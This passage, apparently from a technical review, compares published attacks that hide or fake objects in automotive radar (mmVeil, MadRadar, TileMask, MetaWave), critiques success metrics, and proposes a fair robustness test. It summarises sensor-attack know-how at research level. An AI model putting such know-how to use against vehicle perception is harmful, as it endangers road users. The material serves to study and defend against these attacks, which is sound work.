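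| mmVeil (Akinwale and colleagues) | The radar's position, resolution and CFAR settings | CFAR finds no moving object anywhere in the map | Outdoors, 10 to 15 m |
| MadRadar hiding attack (Hunt and colleagues) | The vehicles' positions and speeds; estimates the radar settings | No detection near the vehicle's true distance and speed | Simulation, and a prototype at 1.5 GHz |
| mmSpoof (Vennam and colleagues) | Nothing about the radar in advance | A small error in the ghost's distance and speed | Driving, with a commercial 24 GHz radar |
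| MetaWave (Chen and colleagues) | The radar's frequency and bandwidth | A shifted reading, or an object that vanishes or appears | 20 indoor and outdoor places, 24 GHz |

MadRadar is black-box with respect to the radar's settings, while TileMask is white-box with respect to both the radar and the network. Knowing a radar's settings is different from knowing a network's weights, although MadRadar seems to have the harder task. An attacker who has estimated the chirps already knows most of what matters about a CFAR pipeline, because the detection rule is public, but would still know nothing about a network's weights.

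The definition of success can change a result even when the underlying data are the same. Let P₀ be the share of frames in which the radar detects an object without an attack, and P₁ the share with one. The usual attack success rate for hiding is

1 − P₁

which includes frames that the radar would have missed anyway. The share of detections that the attack removes is

(P₀ − P₁)/P₀

With TileMask, the detection rate falls from P₀ = 95% to P₁ = 7%, so the attack success rate (1 − P₁) and the share of detections removed ((P₀ − P₁)/P₀) are both about 93%. But if a radar detects a distant pedestrian in only 50% of frames and an attack lowers this to 45%, the attack success rate is 55%, although the attack removed only a tenth of the detections. The success rate therefore makes attacks on a detector that already performs poorly look more powerful than they are.

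The detection probability in the CFAR formulas applies to a single cell, but a car has to exceed the threshold in enough cells to form a cluster.

A detector's threshold also affects the comparison. In *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset*, the network had a higher false-alarm rate than OS-CFAR in the tests with elevation, but not in those without it. Some of its detection advantage in the tests with elevation may come from a more permissive threshold, and a test under attack would have the same problem.

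Robustness to attacks that hide real objects is little evidence of robustness to attacks that create false ones (ghosts). A study that tests only hiding attacks can make a poor detector look robust, because a detector that reports an object everywhere would resist all of them. Testing only ghost attacks has the same problem, since a detector that never reports anything would resist those.

The settings also favour different sides. An attacker who adds a false signal to a recording does not have to aim or synchronise a transmitter. According to Dorje and colleagues, only a few papers have demonstrated attacks on FMCW radar in hardware, all with custom-built equipment and simple point targets. The spoofing device in the TileMask study costs nearly 200 times as much as one of the tiled panels, so the two attacks would not be equally dangerous even if they succeeded equally often.

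Distance is a less obvious difficulty. Ordean and Garcia point out that the CFAR window's size sets the shortest distance the radar can measure, because the reference cells must fit in front of the tested cell. With eight reference cells and four guard cells on each side, this distance is 1.8 m for 0.15 m range cells but 18 m for 1.5 m cells. A long-range radar with this window and 1.5 m cells would miss a car for most of the TileMask approach even without an attack, unless its software used a one-sided window at close range.

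### What the systematic reviews say about radar

Reviews of the wider field give some idea of how well attacks on a single component predict a vehicle's behaviour. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Only four of their 34 attack categories concern radar, and those four contain five papers in total.

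For each category, they traced how a sensor error could reach the brakes or steering. In their analysis, injected radar signals affect braking or steering only if the vehicle detects objects by radar alone, and tags that falsify a measurement do so only if the vehicle gives radar more weight than the other sensors. Across all sensors, researchers had tested 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several sensors.

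These are expert judgements, not measurements. Two specialists drew each path by hand and then resolved their differences. The review also states that hiding attacks must saturate the radar with strong signals, which is inconsistent with MadRadar's use of a small patch of clutter.

One of the review's own experiments shows why the stages after detection matter. Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby object from car to motorcycle in a system that combines camera and lidar. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track after half a second. The new track was too short for the software to predict the object's motion. According to the review, Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, also use an object's type when they link detections. An attack that makes a radar network misclassify a car could therefore remove the car's track, even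 if the network still detects an object in every frame.

Other features of a complete system also protect it. Apollo smooths the paths of objects and may not predict the motion of nearly stationary ones, which would weaken some attacks that work on a simplified chain of models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests on such chains may not show how effective an attack would be on a real vehicle.

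Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reached similar conclusions from 48 studies of attacks on perception. Most of the studies concerned a single sensor, real-world testing was limited, and researchers tended to evaluate attacks over short periods. Adding sensors does not guarantee safety, since Khan and colleagues also describe an earlier attack with objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once.

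The published comparisons also lack replication. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (2024), Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues examined 12 well-known attacks, none involving radar, on drones and other robotic vehicles. Six failed at first. The attacks required an average of 4.4 preconditions, many of which the original papers did not mention. After Kim and colleagues met these preconditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked. They also analysed 30,059 logs from real vehicles and found that, on average, 57% of the configurations were vulnerable.

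Radar attacks probably also have preconditions, since mmVeil's success depended heavily on the radar's resolution settings. If another laboratory failed to reproduce TileMask, that would be weak evidence against it unless the laboratory had checked details like these. A successful replication on one car would not show how many cars on the road are vulnerable.

### A test that would compare like with like

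A fair test would run the same raw radar samples through four pipelines: either CFAR with clustering or a learned detector, each with and without the same tracker. If the radar stores its raw samples, one drive can supply all four. Researchers could add injected ghosts and clutter to the recorded samples, because radio signals add up in the receiver. A tiled panel replaces part of the car's echo, so testing it requires separate drives with and without the panel. Researchers would still have to test injected signals live, because adding them to recordings leaves out the difficulty of aiming a transmitter and the possibility of overloading the receiver.

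The detection thresholds have to be comparable before any attack begins. Testers could adjust each pipeline until they all report the same number of false objects per hour of ordinary driving, then keep the thresholds fixed. Counting false alarms per cell would not work, because some detectors mark cells and others list objects. According to *CFARnet*, learned detectors do not automatically keep the same false alarm rate when conditions change, so testers would need to check the rates separately in rain, in tunnels and in dense traffic.

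Showing that a pipeline rarely reports false objects takes many hours of driving. If it reports none in n hours, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n per hour. The Delft dataset has 16,975 frames, or 28 minutes at ten frames a second, so a pipeline that reported no false objects in the whole dataset would only rule out rates above roughly six per hour.

Each attacker should have the same resources, including transmitted power, panel area, money and the number of practice runs against the victim's equipment. The testers should repeat the attacks at several resource levels, since the pipeline that resists weak attacks better might resist strong ones worse.

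The attacks should be tailored to each pipeline, as an adaptive attacker's would be. The attacker would fill enough reference cells to control the threshold in OS-CFAR, and would follow the gradients of a network. If the pipeline includes a tracker, the false echo would also have to stay inside the tracker's gate. The first round could be white-box, with the attacker knowing both the radar and the pipeline, and in the second the attacker would have to estimate both.

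Running each finished attack on the other pipelines would show whether TileMask's panels hide a car from CFAR. In the recorded scenes, the testers could also check the strength of the hiding attacks by comparing the power they need with the power needed to cancel the car's echo completely. An optimised attack that needs more power than full cancellation is a poor attack, and its failure would be weak evidence that the pipeline is robust.

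The results should count braking decisions, not frames. A missed braking occurs if the tracker confirms the car too late to stop. With speed v, deceleration a and a confirmation time t, the first detection has to come no later than

v²/2a + vt

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 17 m to stop if a rule requires three detections before braking, which takes at least 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second. The TileMask approaches began at 20 m, which leaves only two or three frames in which the first detection can come early enough for the car to stop. A test of missed braking has to start much further away. Testers should report needless braking, meaning a brake command for an object that isn't there, separately for ordinary driving and for ghost attacks.

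Frames from one approach resemble one another, so each approach should count as one observation. Because all pipelines process the same recordings, only the approaches where two pipelines give different results help show which is better. Suppose the results differ in 10 of 100 approaches and one pipeline is right in nine of those. Two equally good pipelines would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, so even a test of 100 approaches could reveal a clear difference.
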